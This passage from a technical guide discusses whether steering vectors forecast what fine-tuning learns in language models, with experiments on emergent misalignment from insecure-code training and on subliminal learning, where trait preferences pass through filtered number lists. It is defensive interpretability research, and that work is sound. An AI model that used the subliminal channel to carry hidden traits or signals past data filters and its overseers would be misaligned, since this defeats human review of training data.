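- Forecast: at layer 18, the fine-tuning shift will have a higher cosine similarity to this vector than to any of the random ones. Projecting the vector out of the fine-tuned model will remove at least half of the gain in safe choices.

The forecast covers the direction claim and the dependence claim separately, so either can fail without the other. It would also be sensible to specify a result that would count as evidence of a new route.

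### Why more flexible interventions pass more often

If a contrastive vector fails, a developer can try a more flexible intervention, such as a trained vector or a ReFT edit. She can also combine several contrastive vectors into a subspace, as some studies of character traits do. But the more an intervention can learn from examples of the behaviour, the less its success shows about what was already in the model.

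Counting the adjustable numbers gives a rough idea of the difference. In a model with a residual stream of 4,096 entries, a contrastive vector has only its strength left to tune, while a trained vector has 4,096 adjustable numbers. A rank-4 ReFT edit at one layer has 32,772, because R and M each have four rows of 4,096 and b adds four more. The edit's effect also varies with the input.

An experiment by Hsu and colleagues shows how much flexibility in steering strength can achieve alone. They kept each steering direction fixed but trained its strength to depend on the current activation, using ten examples per task. They did this for both extracted and random directions. The table gives average accuracy over the 11 tasks.

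| Direction | Strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fixed | 32.0% | 35.6% | 24.7% | 22.9% |
| Extracted | Fixed | 65.1% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 51.3% |
| Random | Learned | 72.4% | 65.6% | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Extracted | Learned | 86.5% | 88.0% | 83.6% | 58.9% |

On Qwen, a random direction with a learned strength did better than an extracted direction with a fixed strength. A random direction contains no information about the task, so the improvement must have come from learning the strength. In the rank-one update u(a·x), the researchers picked u at random and trained only a. A developer who passed the steering test with a random u would have no reason to expect fine-tuning to use that direction.

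Wehner and colleagues cite Wang and Veitch (2024), who found that optimised edits were very effective even at random places in a network. So an optimised edit that works at a particular place doesn't show that the model stores the concept there.

For failures, the trained vector is the more informative test. If a contrastive vector fails, the developer may have picked a poor vector. If a well-trained vector also fails at every layer, adding a constant vector is probably not enough to produce the behaviour, and any fine-tune that succeeds will probably make changes that depend on the input. It is best to run both tests. If the contrastive vector fails and the trained one works, a usable direction exists, but the model may not have associated it with the behaviour before training.

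### Steering, ReFT and LoRA compared

Hsu and colleagues also compared fixed vectors with LoRA and ReFT, all at rank one and applied at every token. They extracted most vectors from 200 labelled prompts. They used ten more prompts with model answers to choose the vectors' strength and to train the LoRA and ReFT edits, then tested each method on 50 new prompts per task. The averages below exclude a task that involved overcoming the model's refusals.

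| Model | Fixed vector | ReFT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 76.8% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.1% | 84.9% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.6% | 73.7% | 82.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 65.1% | 62.4% |

Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. For avoiding repetition on Qwen, the vector scored 10% and LoRA 100%. For step-by-step mathematics, the vector scored 30%, slightly below the unmodified model's 32%, and LoRA scored 76%. In both cases, someone relying on the steering test would have wrongly expected fine-tuning to do poorly.

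Steering also outperformed fine-tuning on some tasks. The vector produced overly elaborate vocabulary 69% of the time on Qwen, compared with 32% for LoRA. On the refusal task, the vectors succeeded 39–76% of the time across the four models, while LoRA succeeded 1–2% of the time and ReFT never did, no better than the unmodified model. So, at least for training on ten examples, steering success did not predict even that fine-tuning would produce the behaviour. A larger fine-tuning run might well have succeeded. The comparison also favoured the vectors because the researchers chose the vectors' strength by scoring generated answers, while LoRA and ReFT learned only to predict the ten example answers.

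Hsu and colleagues also used each method's directions to detect whether a prompt contained the relevant concept. In Llama-3.1-8B, the extracted directions were right 95.1% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 71.9% for LoRA's directions, 68.8% for ReFT's and 66.5% for random ones. If LoRA had learned the extracted directions at most layers, its directions should have matched their accuracy. This is evidence against the claim that fine-tuning learns the same direction, though only for very small fine-tunes that spread their changes over every layer.

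*AxBench* (2025), a larger benchmark, tests whether a method can bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. The table shows overall scores for 500 concepts. Bao and colleagues gathered these scores from several papers. The table includes directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into tens of thousands of features.

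| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 |
| Rank-4 ReFT | 0.701 | 0.777 |
| Trained vector, varied strengths in training | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| Trained vector, strength fixed at 1 in training | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| Sparse autoencoder | not given | 0.546 |
| Contrastive vector | 0.297 | 0.322 |

The best trained vectors roughly matched ReFT, so adding a constant vector was enough for this kind of behaviour. That may not hold for caution, which, unlike mentioning a bridge, requires the model to compare two options first. The contrastive vectors scored less than half as high as the best trained ones, although a better vector existed at the same layer. Even gradient descent almost completely failed when the researchers kept the strength at 1 throughout training, so a trained vector's failure means little unless the training was sound.

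Wehner and colleagues found that, in 25 papers comparing steering with fine-tuning, steering controlled the behaviour better in 72% and worse in 20%. (Their table lists 18 wins, 3 ties and 5 losses, a total of 26.) This count provides little evidence about constant vectors because it treats ReFT as a steering method, counts each paper once after averaging over its tasks, and draws mostly on papers that propose a steering method, as Wehner and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that steering did better in every comparison with fewer than 500 training examples. In Hsu and colleagues' later results, however, LoRA trained on ten examples beat the fixed vector on average in all four models when the refusal task was left out.

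Failed attempts are also less likely to be published. For the seven concepts that researchers steer most often, the survey lists 83 successes and 2 failures. That ratio isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that a developer's own vector will work.

### Signs that a vector will be unreliable

Some behaviours are hard to steer even with a procedure that works for others. Braun found two warning signs of this in the contrast pairs, and both can be measured before steering.

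The first is disagreement among the pairs. Each pair gives a difference vector, and the steering vector is the average of these. Suppose two pairs give (3, 1) and (3, −1). The average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the pairs give (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity falls to 0.32. The differences are equally long in both cases, but in the second they mostly cancel out when averaged.

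The second sign is overlap between the two sets of activations. Braun projected them onto the line through their averages and computed

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²))

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages along the line and σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the sets barely overlap. If both standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1 and many activations fall on the wrong side.

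Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement and higher d′ were both associated with stronger steering and fewer prompts on which the vector backfired. Braun measured steering on prompts not used to make the vectors, so both measures predicted how well the vectors would work on new prompts. But these results come from one model, one layer and multiple-choice questions. Tan and colleagues found that the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in Llama and Qwen models, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the behaviour or its dataset.

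Braun's explanation is that a constant vector is too simple to represent some behaviours. If so, fine-tuning for a behaviour with low agreement should rely more on changes that depend on the input, and the direction claim should hold less well. Braun did no fine-tuning, so this is still a guess. Low agreement can also mean that the pairs mix two behaviours, such as avoiding losses and disliking uncertainty. The developer should then separate the pairs by behaviour and repeat the test.

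### How the test can mislead

A test can fail because the vector is poor. Sparse autoencoders, for example, had weak results on *AxBench*. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later selected and labelled their features with a supervised method, and they came close to the benchmark's LoRA reference, so the earlier scores had partly reflected which features were picked. A developer should therefore record a failure as "this vector didn't work" until she has tried other pairs, layers and strengths, and a trained vector.

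A steering vector can also pass a test just by making certain output tokens more likely. A vector that raises the probability of the word "safe", or of whichever letter marks the safe option, will score well on many caution tests without affecting how the model weighs a gamble. As one precaution against this, *AxBench*'s instructions for writing training answers call for the concept but discourage copying words from its definition.

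The developer can check for token pressure by swapping the letters, rewording the options and reading longer answers. She can also ask the steered model which option is riskier. If the vector only favours the safe option's letter, the model will start to get this question wrong, whereas a change in preference should leave most of its answers correct. Fine-tuning on examples with balanced letters and varied wording doesn't consistently reward token pressure, so a vector that passed the steering test that way is a poor guide to what the model will learn in training.

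## Checking the forecast after training and scoring it

After training, the developer can compute the fine-tuning shift s and compare it with the saved vector v. She has four checks, each more demanding than the last: she can measure the angle between v and s, add s to the starting model, undo s inside the fine-tuned model, or train again with the direction removed throughout.

### The cosine and what to compare it with

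The first check is the cosine similarity:

cos(v, s) = v·s / (|v| |s|)

The cosine between the shift and v tests only the direction claim. Its square is the share of the shift's squared length that lies along v, so with a cosine of 0.17, 97% of the squared length is orthogonal to v.

The developer forecast that the shift would be closer to her caution vector than to any of 20 random vectors, which is too easy a test. The cosine between random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Qwen2.5-32B's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.014, and the largest of 20 random cosines will usually be below 0.04. A shift with a cosine of 0.05 to her caution vector would confirm her forecast, but a fine-tune that had nothing to do with caution could easily produce one.

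Real shifts overlap more than random directions do because activations vary far more along some directions than along others. Fine-tuning on almost any set of short answers also changes length, tone and format, and a contrastive vector may include some of the same changes. The developer therefore needs a control fine-tune with the same starting model, number of steps and style of text, but without the behaviour. She could train on the same gambles, with the safe option randomly chosen in half of them, and then compare cos(v, s) with cos(v, s_control). A control of this kind gave the figure of about 0.1 in the subliminal learning study.

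With several behaviours, she can also subtract the average shift from each shift, and the average steering vector from each steering vector. When Blank and colleagues did this, each trait's steering vector still matched its own fine-tuning shift, while the cosines for mismatched pairs were typically near zero. This is better evidence than a high cosine alone, because a component shared by every fine-tune can't explain the match.

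The choice of null changes how to read Drake and Eberstadt's results in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on code with security holes, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions (emergent misalignment). They then compared the resulting shift with a direction that separates misaligned from aligned responses. The cosine was 0.17 for rank-one LoRA and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Both are many times larger in magnitude than the null of 0.014. But 0.17 looks modest compared with a control of around 0.1, which comes from another model and task.

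The change of sign is harder to dismiss, because full fine-tuning moved the model away from the direction even though the data and starting weights were identical. After full fine-tuning, only 0.3% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 3.4% after low-rank LoRA. The developer should therefore state the training method in her forecast, since a forecast based on the same vector could be right for LoRA but wrong for full fine-tuning.

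As Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument implies, a low cosine doesn't prove that training took a new route. Suppose that u is the only direction that affects the behaviour, and that w and w′ are perpendicular directions with no effect. All three have length 1. If v = u + 3w and s = u + 3w′, then v and s have exactly the same effect on the behaviour, but

cos(v, s) = 1 / (√10 × √10) = 0.1

Later evidence on refusal suggests that vectors pointing in different directions can also drive largely interchangeable circuits. The training data matter too. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow fine-tuning left a clear average shift in activations even on unrelated web text, while broad chat training left little or none. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents substantially weakened the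 traces.

A high cosine doesn't prove that the behaviour depends on v either. If s = 9v + u, where v now has length 1 and no effect on the behaviour, the cosine between v and s is 0.99. Removing v would not change the behaviour, which comes entirely from the small remainder u.

### What raw activations and sparse features measure

Discussions of how much fine-tuning changes a model often use a different cosine, the one between the whole activation before training and the whole activation after it. This cosine is usually very high. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, computed it for Gemma 3 1B after full fine-tuning on four separate tasks. He also passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder with 262,000 features, trained on the starting model, and computed the cosine between the feature activations before and after training. The table gives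 both cosines at the end of training.

| Task | Raw, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the lowest figure, where its table has 0.557.)

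The two measures disagree because the raw cosine compares h with h + s, so it mostly reflects what the two activations share. If s is perpendicular to h and 29% as long, the cosine is still 0.96. In the invented three-token example, "ship" was (5, −1) and "bet" was (5, 1). Their cosine is 0.92, although they have opposite values in the only entry that varies. A raw cosine of 0.96 is therefore compatible with a large change in behaviour.

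The autoencoder subtracts a learned baseline, computes a reading for each feature, and sets every reading below a threshold to zero. The threshold can greatly magnify a small change. Suppose two features have a threshold of 1 and their readings go from (1.05, 0.95) to (0.95, 1.05). The cosine between these two pairs of readings is 0.995, but after the threshold they become (1.05, 0) and (0, 1.05), and the cosine is zero. The autoencoder learned its features from the starting model, so it may also describe the fine-tuned model's activations less well, which would lower the figure further. To interpret 0.557, we would want to know how a random change of the same size affects the features.

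Neither measure involves the steering vector. A raw cosine of 0.96 doesn't support the forecast that training will strengthen an existing direction, and a feature cosine of 0.557 doesn't count against it. The model could learn the behaviour in a new way while the raw cosine stays high, and greatly strengthening one existing direction could change many features.

Chopra also looked for the main directions of change after subtracting the average change, which is the fine-tuning shift itself. On logical inference, one direction accounted for 78.7% of the variance at layer 7 and 32.6% at layer 22. These percentages measure how the rest of the change varied from token to token, which a constant vector can't reproduce, so the higher figure at layer 7 isn't evidence for a single steering vector in early layers.

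### Adding the shift to the starting model

The second check measures how much of the behaviour the shift can produce on its own. If B is the score for the behaviour, the share recovered is

R = [B(start + s) − B(start)] / [B(tuned) − B(start)]

In a made-up example, the starting model makes safe choices 45% of the time and the fine-tuned model 85%, a gain of 40 percentage points. Adding s to the starting model raises its rate to 75%, a gain of 30 points. R is then 30/40, or 75%, which means a constant shift is enough to produce three quarters of the gain from fine-tuning.

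The developer should add s at the layer where she measured it, without rescaling it. If she searches over layers and strengths, she is running the steering test again with a better vector, and R can exceed 100%.

A high R does not test her own vector, because s may point somewhere else. To do that, she can add only the part of the shift that lies along v:

(v̂·s) v̂

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. This applies her direction in the amount that training used. If s recovers 75% of the gain and this part recovers 5%, a constant shift explains most of the behaviour but she had the wrong one.

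Random vectors of the same length are a reasonable null, but their effect is not always zero. Drake and Eberstadt took a misalignment direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. This made 2.83% of answers misaligned, but random directions made about 1.1% misaligned, which is more than a third of that rate. The shift from a control fine-tune is a stricter comparison, because training actually moves the model in that direction.

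Like the steering test, this check can't show that the fine-tuned model produces the behaviour by the same mechanism as steering. A low R is also ambiguous, because averaging removes any part of the change that depends on the input.

### Putting the old component back

The third check starts from the fine-tuned model and undoes its change along v. Minder and colleagues give the formula, here with v in place of their shift:

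h_new = P h_start + (I − P) h_tuned, with P = vvᵀ / |v|²

P picks out the component along v, and I − P keeps everything else. Both models have to process the same text in parallel, because the starting model supplies the component at every token. The share of the gain that disappears is

D = [B(tuned) − B(replaced)] / [B(tuned) − B(start)]

If safe choices fall from 85% to 60% in the invented example, D is 25/40, or 63%.

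Projecting out, the operation in the developer's written forecast, is simpler than replacement, but it removes the whole component along v, including whatever was there before training. If the component was 3 before training and 5 after it, replacement sets it to 3 and projecting out sets it to 0. Projecting out may therefore remove caution that the starting model already had, or produce activations the model has never had. When Drake and Eberstadt projected a misalignment direction out of a model trained on overtly harmful data, misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%. The starting model presumably gave few such answers, so the two operations should test nearly the same thing in that case. They could differ a lot for caution, because the starting model already made safe choices 45% of the time, so the developer should have specified replacement.

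Random vectors are a poor control for replacement because, as Minder and colleagues point out, a random direction may have almost no effect on anything the model computes later. Replacing it would then do nothing, and any real direction would look important by comparison. They instead took the difference between the starting model's activations at two random token positions in chat data, which probably lies among the directions the model uses. They averaged over 64 such differences.

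In their experiments the behaviour score was the loss on next-token prediction. Replacing the component along the shift made three models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and clearly more so than replacing it along random differences. On ordinary text it made the Qwen and Llama models slightly better, which suggests that the shift was partly overfitting. It made Gemma 3 1B slightly worse on ordinary text, but so did the random replacements, because the model's activations had moved so far in training that restoring old values along any direction disrupted it. After a long fine-tune, a large D may therefore partly measure damage caused by the replacement itself.

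D and R can add up to more than 100% because they are not shares of one total. In one of Blank and colleagues' settings, where the teacher had itself been fine-tuned to prefer cats, adding the student's shift to the starting model produced 58% of the preference, and removing it from the student eliminated over 80%. We would expect this if the direction works together with other changes, since adding it alone would then produce less of the preference than removing it eliminates.

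A small D can also be misleading, because training may have strengthened two directions that are each enough to produce a cautious choice. Undoing only one of them then changes little. To check for this, the developer can replace v and the other main directions of change together, and see whether this reduces cautious choices more than the separate replacements suggest.

### An old pathway with a new readout

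Replacement can also fail to show that the behaviour depends on v. Fine-tuning can leave the component along v unchanged but change how later layers use it. Replacing the fine-tuned model's component with the starting model's then has no effect, because the two are the same.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned models to report whether someone had injected a steering vector and which concept it stood for. In Gemma 2 9B, they injected a vector v at layer 28 and measured the resulting disturbance at layer 41, the last layer. A single linear formula, Av + b, predicted the disturbance for concepts it had not been fitted on, with a cosine similarity of about 0.85. A formula that only rescaled v reached 0.44, so the layers in between were rotating the vector as well as amplifying it.

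They then skipped those layers and injected the predicted disturbance at layer 41. The model reported an injection with probability 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 from ordinary steering. Without an injection the probability was 0.348, and with the raw vector injected at layer 41 it was 0.326.

The starting model had a similar formula, which predicted that model's own disturbances with a cosine of 0.79. But when Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected the starting model's prediction into the fine-tuned model, it did not trigger a report. They concluded that fine-tuning had redirected an existing pathway towards a new readout.

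The swap is good evidence that the readout changed, but the evidence that the pathway existed before fine-tuning is weaker. Almost any network responds roughly linearly to a small perturbation, so such a formula would probably fit many models. The scores of 0.79 and 0.83 (the latter for the fine-tuned model in that comparison) measure how well each formula predicts its own model, not how much the two have in common. All of this evidence also comes from one model.

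If the interpretation is right, it doesn't fit neatly under either reweighting or a new route. The same forecast could succeed at layer 28 and fail at layer 41. The developer's entry named layer 18, so she should grade it there. She should also compare projecting out with replacement. If projecting out v removes the gain and replacement doesn't, a likely explanation is a new readout of an old component, although damage from projecting out could produce the same result.

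### Training again with the direction removed

The last check takes a second fine-tune. During every forward pass of training, the developer replaces h with

h − (v̂·h) v̂

so that nothing can travel along v. If the model learns the behaviour much less well than in the ordinary run, training needed the direction to get there.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt ran this check on insecure code with low-rank training. Removing the direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction reduced them only to 4.4%. The model still learned to write the insecure code. Both controls are necessary, because a model that learned nothing would also show no misalignment.

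About a third of the misalignment survived when v was blocked, but this doesn't mean that a third of it was learned another way in the ordinary run. Blocking v tests whether training can produce the behaviour without that direction, and gives little evidence about whether the ordinary run used it. Even if all of the behaviour had survived, the ordinary run might have relied entirely on v. This check shows how much the training method depends on v, which is more than the other three checks can show, but it doesn't show how the first model produces the behaviour.

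Subtracting a fixed amount of v during training can strengthen the behaviour it is meant to prevent, so it can't replace projecting v out. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a full fine-tuning run on bad medical advice away from the misalignment direction, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. Matched random vectors left them at or below the original level, and the result held in three training runs. A plausible reason is that the weights learn to add back what the intervention removes, which leaves too much of v once the intervention stops. Conversely, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found that adding an "evil" vector while training a Qwen model on malicious answers reduced its final score for the trait from 91.7 to 33.3 out of 100. Projection avoids this problem because it sets the component along v to zero, however large training makes it.

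Removing the direction from the gradient is a different intervention. Grant and colleagues altered the component along the trait vector v in the gradient on the activations, at every layer. Forcing the component's sign changed how much of the trait the model acquired, so the component matters. But deleting it weakened but didn't eliminate the protection that the added "evil" vector gave, so it can't be the whole explanation for that protection. Deleting it also doesn't stop the activations from moving along v. A change to an earlier matrix can shift the inputs of a later one, whose output may then have a component along v even if no gradient did.

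In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, deleting part of the gradient had a more decisive effect. That paper (2026) trained a small network on a teacher's outputs that had no direct connection with recognising handwritten digits, and the network learned to recognise digits anyway. At each step, if g is the gradient of the training loss and t the gradient of the digit-recognition loss, both with respect to the weights, the method replaces g with

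g − (g·t / |t|²) t

whenever g·t is positive. This stopped the network from acquiring the skill. To first order, a small step along −g lowers the digit loss in proportion to g·t, and the formula makes that product zero. The intervention thus blocks progress on the behaviour by any route. It provides no evidence about a particular direction in the activations, and a developer who ran it with her caution loss would learn nothing about her caution vector.

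### Counting hits against the base rate

A single fine-tune can show whether one forecast was right. Testing whether steering success predicts how training produces a behaviour requires repeating the comparison on many behaviours and counting how many fall into each of four cells. A behaviour's cell depends on whether the vector passed the steering test and whether training reweighted the vector's direction or produced the behaviour another way.

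The rule for classifying outcomes should be fixed in advance. An outcome could count as reweighting if the cosine exceeds that of the control fine-tune by a stated margin and replacement removes at least half of the gain. If the behaviour appears without meeting both conditions, it could count as a new route. This puts mixed cases under new routes, which makes the rule a strict test of the forecast. Behaviours that training failed to produce belong in a separate count, since there is no route to classify.

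The following results for 20 behaviours are invented.

| | Reweighting | New route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering succeeded | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Steering failed | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 20 |

When steering succeeded, training reweighted the direction for 13 of 15 behaviours, or 87%. Training did so for 16 of the 20 behaviours overall, so always predicting reweighting, without testing anything, would be right 80% of the time. Knowing that steering succeeded raises the probability of reweighting by only seven percentage points.

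A forecaster who uses the steering test, predicting reweighting after each success and a new route after each failure, gets 13 + 2 = 15 right, one fewer than a forecaster who always predicts reweighting. Even after a failed test, reweighting is the more likely outcome, at three in five (bottom row), so the test result should never change the prediction.

It could still improve the probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for reweighting and 0 for a new route. Lower scores are better. Forecasting an 80% chance of reweighting every time scores 0.160, while forecasting 87% after a success and 60% after a failure scores 0.147. That small improvement is overstated, because the probabilities come from the same 20 cases used to score them. It may also be luck. If the four new routes were scattered at random among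 the 20 behaviours, two or more would land among the five failures about a quarter of the time.

If the top row stayed the same but all five behaviours in the bottom row took a new route, reweighting would still follow steering success 13 times out of 15, but its base rate would drop to 65%. The steering rule would then get 18 out of 20 right, compared with 13 for the constant forecaster. The test's value therefore depends on what happens when steering fails, and researchers can't learn that by fine-tuning only for behaviours that steer well. Published work offers little evidence on this because it contains so few failed steering attempts.

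The same table can compare steering with other predictors that take little compute, such as the direction of the first gradient step. For any of them, the base rate applies only to the kind of behaviour and training in the sample. Twenty animal preferences learned with rank-8 LoRA are closer to one case repeated than to twenty separate cases. If Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment had been one of the 20, its column could have depended on whether the model was trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning.

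## Preferences and hidden facts: did steering foretell what fine-tuning learned?

Blank and colleagues came close to testing directly whether steering predicts what fine-tuning learns in their study of subliminal learning. For each of 16 animals, they measured how well a vector steered the model, before fine-tuning, towards naming that animal as its favourite. They then fine-tuned the model and checked whether it had acquired the preference.

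The teacher is the starting model with an instruction such as "You love cats" at the top of its prompt. It continues 10,000 lists of numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers, and a second model discards lists with possible references to cats, such as a 9 for nine lives. The student begins as a copy of the starting model, without the instruction. Blank and colleagues trained it on the remaining lists with rank-8 LoRA for two epochs (passes through the data), then asked it 50 questions about its favourite animal.

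Students based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named cats 67.7% of the time on average, compared with 2.0% for the starting model. Results varied a lot between runs, and the 95% confidence interval from six runs was 49.0% to 86.4%.

### The teacher's vector and the student's

The teacher vector is the contrastive vector between the cat instruction and a neutral one, computed on the number prompts. The student vector is the fine-tuning shift on the same prompts, with both models given the neutral instruction. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the cosine similarity between the two vectors rose steadily for every trait tracked. For students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, the similarity stayed near 0.1.

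Blank and colleagues then removed the teacher vector from the teacher but kept the instruction. Students trained on the resulting numbers acquired almost no preference for cats. When they used the vector instead of the instruction, students named cats about 20 times as often as the starting model did. Adding the student vector to the starting model also induced the preference, and the replacement test described earlier removed over half of the student's preference.

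These tests didn't all use the same vector. For Qwen, the teacher vector came from layer 23 in one test and layer 20 in another, while the student vector came from layer 10 and was applied at every layer. A developer who has to choose one layer before training faces a harder task.

Blank and colleagues write in their conference abstract that a single steering vector mediates subliminal learning. In the full paper they say that subliminal learning is "primarily mediated" by a single steering vector, which fits the replacement test better.

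They also explain how lists of numbers can carry a preference for cats. Adding a cat vector makes the model talk about cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model picks. The filter removes mentions of cats but leaves these changes in the numbers. A student model can reproduce the numbers by learning the vector, which also makes it prefer cats.

One measurement supports this directly. Blank and colleagues added the teacher vector to the starting model at a single token position, which lowered the loss on the teacher's numbers from 0.727 to 0.682 per token. Giving the model the full cat instruction lowered it to 0.586, so the vector achieved about a third of the instruction's improvement. A developer could run the same check before training by measuring whether a steering vector lowers the loss on the training data. If it doesn't, gradient descent is unlikely to move the model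 along it, at least at first.

### Sixteen animals

To forecast what students would learn, Blank and colleagues steered Qwen with each animal's teacher vector and recorded the highest rate at which it named the animal. The correlation of 0.752 mentioned earlier is between this rate and the trained student's. Steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students did not learn to prefer any of them.

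Peacocks were an exception, because the vector steered well but the student had not acquired the preference after two epochs. After ten, it named peacocks about as often as the steered model did. This later result supports the forecast only if longer training wouldn't also have produced some of the preferences that steering failed to induce. A fair test would train students for ten epochs on all 16 animals, though Blank and colleagues note that their results were less clear when they trained Qwen for that long.

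A measured rate of zero doesn't prove that training had no effect, either. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, fine-tuned all of Qwen's weights on 500,000 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. For about a thousand steps the model almost never answered "cat", even though the probability it gave that word was rising smoothly. The evaluation sampled only from the model's most likely words, so it missed the growing preference. The peacock student may have been at the same stage after two epochs.

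Blank and colleagues found a similar relationship in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Strong steering made these models name the animal whatever the question, even when asked for their least favourite, so the researchers counted only settings in which the model named the animal in answer to such questions less than 10% of the time. The developer needs the same safeguard against a caution vector that merely makes the model say "safe".

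### Why this case favours the forecast

The training data came from a model that the instruction had already shifted along the teacher vector. Examples of cautious choices written by hand may not be linked to that vector.

A short calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose the teacher is exactly the starting model with αv added at one layer. Suppose also that the student can only add a constant vector δ at that layer, and starts from δ = 0. The teacher's text contains slightly more of whatever v makes likely, so training on it pushes δ in a related direction. For small α, the first step of gradient descent is proportional to

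αFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly a shift in each direction changes the model's output probabilities. The component of this step along v is proportional to αvᵀFv. That number is never negative, and it is zero only if v has no first-order effect on the output. Training therefore starts by moving the student partly towards v, whatever v represents. (It needn't move exactly along v, because F favours the directions that affect the output most.)

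Real students train LoRA matrices at many layers, so the calculation is only a guide, but the experimental results agree with it. Blank and colleagues generated numbers from teachers steered with either random vectors or randomly chosen features of a sparse autoencoder. The students learned these vectors too, with cosines above 0.5 within the first 1,000 steps, even though the random vectors corresponded to no trait. Vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang steered only weakly, and students learned those directions without picking up much of the style.

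In these experiments, the steering test predicted whether the learned direction would show up in behaviour. It didn't predict which direction training would learn, because students learned the teacher's direction whether or not steering with it induced the behaviour. The four animals that failed the test don't help to measure how often training produces a preference through a different direction, because training never produced a preference for them.

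Even subliminal learning doesn't always work through a constant vector. It also occurs in small networks that recognise handwritten digits, where a student can exceed 50% accuracy after training on teacher outputs unrelated to digits. When Blank and colleagues trained only the biases of such a student, which amounts to training steering vectors, accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing.

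### A simpler predictor

The correlation across animals could also arise because some teachers show their preference more strongly than others. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared steering with this simpler predictor. They made 102 teachers by fine-tuning the small model Pythia-160M to prefer dogs under different training settings. For each teacher, they extracted a vector, measured how much it raised the starting model's probability of answering "dog", and trained a student on the teacher's numbers.

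Steering success had a rank correlation of 0.796 with the student's gain, much like the result across animals, while the teacher's own preference had a correlation of 0.859. After Tang and colleagues controlled for that preference, steering success had no detectable relationship with the gain and explained an extra 0.3 percentage points of the variation in ranks.

This weakens the evidence for the forecast but doesn't overturn the result for the 16 animals. All 102 teachers preferred dogs, so the comparison can't show why students learn to prefer some animals and not others. In the earlier study, every teacher received the same kind of instruction, and probably most of them stated the preference strongly. If so, the strength of the teacher's preference wouldn't explain why students learned to prefer peacocks but not raccoons. Steering was also close to its maximum possible effect for at least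 53 of the dog teachers, so its effect could do little to distinguish between them.

When comparing animals, another confounder may matter more, namely how often the untrained model already names each one. A model that names an animal fairly often may be both easier to steer towards it and quicker to learn the preference. Tang and colleagues ruled this out by using one animal and one starting model, but a comparison across the 16 animals would have to control for it.

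They also found some transfer between models, whereas Blank and colleagues found none. In Pythia, students sometimes acquired a preference from a teacher with different initial weights and a different order of pretraining data. The effect was usually small. Among students that beat every control, the median gain was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35.3 when teacher and student shared a starting model. We would expect weak transfer between models if numbers carry a preference mainly through side effects peculiar to one model.

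### How the training method changes the result

Blank and colleagues found that students acquired the animal preferences under LoRA but not under full fine-tuning. They also found that students acquired the preference for cats when trained with Adam but not with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), even when the learning rates were adjusted so that both optimisers reached a similar training loss. SGD multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, while Adam also rescales each parameter's update according to the size of its recent gradients.

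Blank and colleagues traced SGD's failure to a small share of LoRA parameters with very large gradients. Under SGD, these parameters dominate the update and overwhelm the weak component along the teacher vector. When they froze the 10% of parameters with the largest gradients and gave the others a uniform scale, SGD transmitted the preference.

Other studies report conflicting results with SGD. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from SGD and AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on the same Qwen model. Blank and colleagues couldn't replicate this. Tang and colleagues later got SGD to work in Pythia with a learning rate several hundred times larger than AdamW's.

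Whether full fine-tuning transmitted the preference depended on the amount of data. Nief and colleagues had found that transmission rose and then fell as LoRA's rank increased, and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Feng showed that part of this pattern came from using one learning rate for every rank. With a tuned rate, low ranks learned the preference from 10,000 lists, while high ranks and full fine-tuning needed many more. Training for 40 epochs on the same 10,000 lists worked less well than training for two epochs on 25,800 different ones.

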